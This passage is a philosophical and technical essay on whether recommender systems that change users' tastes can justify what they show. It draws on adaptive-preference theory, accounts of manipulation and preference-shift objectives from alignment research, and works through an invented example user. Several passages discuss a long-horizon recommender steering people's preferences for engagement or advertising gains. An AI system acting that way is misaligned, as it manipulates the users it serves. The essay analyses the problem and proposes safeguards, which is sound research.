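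A recommender can also affect how much people say they like something. In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues showed participants a predicted rating for a television programme or a joke before they rated it themselves. The researchers had secretly altered some of the predictions. Participants who saw a higher prediction gave higher ratings, and the effect was proportional to the size of the alteration. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

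These experiments show that a recommender can influence how people report an experience they have just had, but not that anyone's taste in comedy changed. A person might give a joke an extra star without wanting to hear more jokes like it. The effect still matters for companies that hope to correct for misleading clicks by collecting ratings. If users see the system's predictions before they rate something, their ratings will partly reflect those predictions.

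## Whether an induced taste can justify what users are shown

The experiments don't settle how often feeds change what people want. Suppose a feed has changed someone's tastes and now satisfies the new ones. Whether her satisfaction justifies what the platform shows her seems to depend on how her tastes changed, and philosophers disagree about which ways of acquiring a taste matter.

### One user's change of taste

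Suppose Ruth used to spend her evenings watching long documentaries. A year after joining a video platform, she prefers short clips and says so sincerely. Her tastes could have changed in several ways.

The platform may have stopped recommending documentaries because they got few clicks. Ruth missed them for a while, then decided that they had always been slow and self-important. This is sour grapes in Elster's sense, and it most directly undermines the platform's defence. The platform would be justifying the absence of documentaries by a preference that their absence produced, and Elster objects to this circularity in *Sour grapes*. The platform can still reply that Ruth was free to search for documentaries. If she instead forgot about them, she had no frustration to escape, so Elster's mechanism does not apply.

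Ruth may instead have watched clips because they were there and come to like them. If she learned to appreciate comic timing, for example, the platform introduced her to something good, and its defence is as strong as before. If she just got used to clips, her enjoyment would still count for something, but it would be a poor reason for choosing this feed over another, since she would have got used to the other one too.

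Or a long-horizon system may have shown clips to Ruth because people who acquire a taste for them see more advertisements per hour. The platform would then be taking credit for meeting a demand it had created for its own benefit, which is closer to manipulation than to sour grapes.

Elster's reversal test would show whether Ruth's old ranking returns when the documentaries return. The test measures how durable her new taste is. It can't detect steering, because a system might profit from teaching her something lasting as well as from giving her a habit, so anyone who objects to steering needs a separate argument.

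### Whether the history of a taste matters

Defenders of the platforms can point out that people choose very little of what shapes their tastes. They like the food they grew up with and the music their friends played. If an unchosen origin disqualified a preference, hardly any preferences would be left to satisfy. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that when something is wrong with an adaptive preference, the fault isn't that it is adaptive. On this view, a critic who thinks Ruth is worse off should explain what is bad about watching clips rather than appeal to Elster.

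Ben Colburn, another philosopher, thinks the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), he reasons that someone who was unaware of the process that gave her a preference cannot correctly understand why she has it, and that this interferes with her autonomy. On the paper's reading, his account rules out manipulation and induced addiction but allows learning and character planning. Few users know much about how a ranking model works, so much of what feeds do might count as covert.

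Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. His wider defence of adaptive preferences relies on the person's own appraisal. If Ruth considers her taste for clips and endorses it, it is rational and worth satisfying, even if she acquired it by adapting. A viewer who watches until three in the morning and wishes she didn't want to does not endorse her preference, so it fails this standard. The standard also explains why many adapted preferences seem harmless, such as a keen runner's new love of swimming after a knee injury.

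It is hard to say what sort of reflection counts. People can reflectively endorse irrational preferences, so not every kind does, but requiring full information about every alternative is too demanding. Bruckner accepts that this question needs more work. It is a particular problem for recommenders, because Ruth can compare clips only with things she knows about, many of which came from the feed.

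Martha Nussbaum objects to taking adapted preferences at face value. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and she defends a list of central human capabilities that matter to anyone's quality of life. She notes that many people throughout history have preferred not to grant women many of these capabilities. A girl whose family never let her go to school might say she doesn't want to go. She might also endorse this preference on reflection, since she learned how to reflect from the same family. Under Nussbaum's approach, her lack of schooling can still count as a loss.

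The list is less useful for judging Ruth's case, since nobody loses a central capability by preferring clips to documentaries. It would be more useful for judging a feed that left people unable to concentrate or take part in politics. But somebody has to draw up the list, so it is open to the platforms' complaint that other people are deciding what users ought to watch. For ordinary tastes in entertainment, the person's own endorsement seems the better standard. Where more is at stake, endorsement is weaker evidence, because whatever narrowed someone's options may also have led her to approve of the result.

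### Steering without a manipulator

If a company deliberately exploited Ruth's weaknesses to make her prefer clips, most philosophers would call it manipulation. But on a real platform, perhaps nobody intended the change. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that without such intent, the usual accounts of manipulation are hard to apply.

Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as the ideal that beliefs should be true. He means the manipulator's own ideals, so a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not manipulating anyone. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, the habit of steering others too much or towards the wrong ends, and thinks the fault lies in failing to see them as capable of making their own decisions. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation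 as deliberately hidden influence on someone's decisions. All three accounts require some intention, although Baron allows it to be subconscious.

Graff considers whose intention it might be on a platform. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions, and a company controls its public statements too tightly for them to be good evidence of any. Each employee may be able to truthfully deny intending or even foreseeing the outcome. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial.

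Pepp and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what explains the influence. They hold that something that influences a person is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. Graff gives the example of Alice, who sees photographs of her friends at parties on a fictional site, becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and buys concert tickets through an advertisement. The site's algorithm has learned that this sequence produces clicks, so the effect on Alice helps to explain what she saw. If her friend Brandon had invited her to the concert at the same moment, her state of mind might have affected her decision just as much, but he would have sent the message regardless of that effect.

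This condition fits the dispute over Russell's argument well. A long-horizon system that showed Ruth clips because changing her tastes would bring it later gains would meet the condition, but a myopic system that changed her tastes as a side effect would not. The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, because a good teacher also chooses explanations for their effect on pupils without manipulating them.

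Graff thinks Pepp and colleagues' approach is promising, but that the outputs of complex learning systems are often impossible to explain. He therefore drops the question of whether the influence is manipulation. He argues that online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This resembles negligence, in that an employer who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if no one can trace a particular cancer to it.

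In Graff's sense, autonomy requires people to be able to act for good reasons and to make choices that cohere with their wider commitments. Fake news interferes with the first, because a falsehood is not a good reason to act. Choices can fail to meet the second requirement even when each one is reasonable. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. Going to one concert doesn't threaten her autonomy, but if the site plays on her insecurity whenever she logs in, she may never get round to learning French, and may eventually question whether she cares about languages at all. Her case would then look much like the fox's, because she would be giving up an ambition after it had come to seem out of reach.

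This account lets critics condemn steering without proving what anyone intended. But it relies on the claim that algorithmic feeds threaten autonomy more than ordinary life does, even though friends, shops and television also interrupt people's plans. Graff argues that platforms differ because they can detect passing moods from small details of behaviour and have no reason to use this ability selectively. He cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, about working out when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. Graff offers his examples as illustrations, not comprehensive evidence that the harm occurs, and acknowledges that research on social media and self-esteem is inconclusive.

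Brown views recommenders more favourably. He thinks authenticity depends partly on acting on desires one endorses and partly on understanding oneself. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She realises she would rather be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The desire is still hers, even though the conversation helped to create it. Recommendations can likewise prompt people to question who they are, although Brown also argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by relying on behaviour.

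So Ruth might look at a feed full of clips and ask herself whether this is really what she likes. The feed may be a poor guide, because a ranking model estimates how people similar to Ruth responded to similar items, and it gives most weight to past behaviour. If she doesn't know this, she may mistake the habits of people like her, or her own habits when tired, for what she really likes. Brown therefore thinks recommenders will help people understand themselves only if users can control them and find out why they recommend what they do.

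### Which preferences should judge the change

An engineer who wanted to avoid harmful changes would still have to decide whether to go by the earlier Ruth's judgment or the later Ruth's. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

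Ruth's situation is ambiguous in this sense, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The system can leave her to find documentaries for herself, show her clips, or show her short documentaries. By her original preferences, a week of each is worth 5, 1 and 6 respectively. After one week of clips, her preferences change, and by her new preferences the values are 2, 8 and 4. The table gives the totals for ten weeks.

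| What the system does | Original preferences | Later preferences | Preferences she has each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Shows clips | 10 | 80 | 73 |
| Shows short documentaries | 60 | 40 | 60 |

An objective that uses her current preferences, week by week, favours the clips, just as it favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Using Ruth's initial preferences favours the short documentaries. But if she had already preferred clips when the system started, the same objective would favour clips permanently, even if she later changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that the objective can push people away from the preferences it uses. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. A system that serves his initial preferences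 steers him into that life and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.

Natural-shift reward scores what a person is shown by the preferences they would have had at each point without the system. Suppose Ruth starts out preferring clips but would have gone back to documentaries after a week if left alone. Ten weeks of clips would then score 8 + (9 × 1) = 17 and ten weeks of short documentaries 4 + (9 × 6) = 58, so this objective avoids lock-in. But it gives no credit for helping people develop tastes they would never have acquired by themselves. The poet also gets the same bad advice, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

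Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Clips fail this test because they score 10 under Ruth's original preferences, against 50 for leaving her alone. Short documentaries pass, with 60 against 50 under her original preferences and 40 against 20 under her later ones. The standard therefore permits influence that both the earlier and the later Ruth would welcome, but it does not always select a single policy. Eight weeks of short documentaries and two of clips would also pass, with scores of 50 and 48, and neither this mixture nor short documentaries alone scores higher under both sets of preferences.

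Without the short documentaries, the only policy that meets the standard is to leave Ruth alone, and the same is true for Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard may often lead to inaction, and suggest this might be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a platform. A chronological feed still selects what people see, and a blank search page favours whatever they already know.

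The other four objectives do no better. Judging everything by a person's final preferences gives the system even more freedom to change them. Considering only the immediate response still permits clickbait. Forbidding any departure from the natural course of someone's preferences often leaves nothing for the system to do. Treating one set of preferences as correct works only if the right set is chosen, and how to choose it was the original problem.

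It may be impossible to tell from the scores alone whether an induced taste justifies what a user is shown. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same scores are given a different story. If Bob had come to love vigorous exercise instead of conspiracy theories, after hating it at first, many people would approve of a system that got him started. This is a reason to consider how a preference changed, and not only what it was before and after.

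### Judging how the change happened

Franklin and colleagues observe that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about what they end up wanting. Ruth might be happy if she came to like clips through a friend's enthusiasm, but resent it if she came to like them because a company profited from the change. The models in the 2024 paper can't represent this directly, because they score what the system does and not the transition from one set of preferences to another.

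Nora Ammann has proposed judging the legitimacy of a change in taste by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She compares several people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks going to concerts, which seems legitimate. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of jazz, which seems illegitimate. A third becomes obsessed after a recommender shows them a stream of jazz videos. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because the person could have stopped watching but did not go looking for jazz, and commercial incentives shaped what they saw.

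This standard has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether jazz is better than silence, or documentaries better than clips. It can also be too strict. Someone who enters a locked clinic to overcome an addiction gives up the ability to change course, and may be right to do so. Ammann accepts that the standard would rule out some good changes, but thinks this is justified to avoid much worse ones.

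Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would instead put limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve people's lives. They propose five:

- It should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values.
- People should be able to endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- It should not move their preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences.
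- When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

The limit on factual error addresses the possibility, which the X experiment did not rule out, that some users changed their political priorities because they came to believe something false. The limit on influence addresses cases like Ruth's. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast videos, and may leave people less able to engage with anything long.

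Kanwal and Tran measure a recommender's influence as the distance, at each step, between the preferences expected with the recommender and those expected under some baseline. The distance must never exceed a maximum, and the sum of the distances must stay within a budget. Suppose Ruth's liking for clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises above the baseline by 0.05 a week. After ten weeks the gap is 0.5 and the sum of the weekly gaps is 2.75. A maximum gap of 0.3 would stop the recommender in the seventh week. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit how fast preferences change, but their definition limits how far Ruth's preferences move from the baseline, so even a very slow change would eventually reach the maximum.

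Kanwal and Tran criticise the unambiguous-desirability standard for recommending inaction too often, and want to govern influence instead of eliminating it. But distance from a baseline can't distinguish learning from manipulation any better than Carroll's earlier penalty could, so the distinction has to depend on which baseline is chosen. Kanwal and Tran suggest, for example, comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. A user's later judgment is no more reliable as a check, because it reflects preferences that the system helped to form. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be.

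To apply these limits, a company would need to measure people's preferences and estimate what they would otherwise have been. Ammann's standard is easier to act on, because a company can make it easier to change course without knowing what anyone wants. The controls and explanations that Brown recommends would be a start. Ruth might have a setting that brought documentaries back and a note explaining why they had disappeared. But if the feed had changed her tastes enough, she might see no reason to use the setting.
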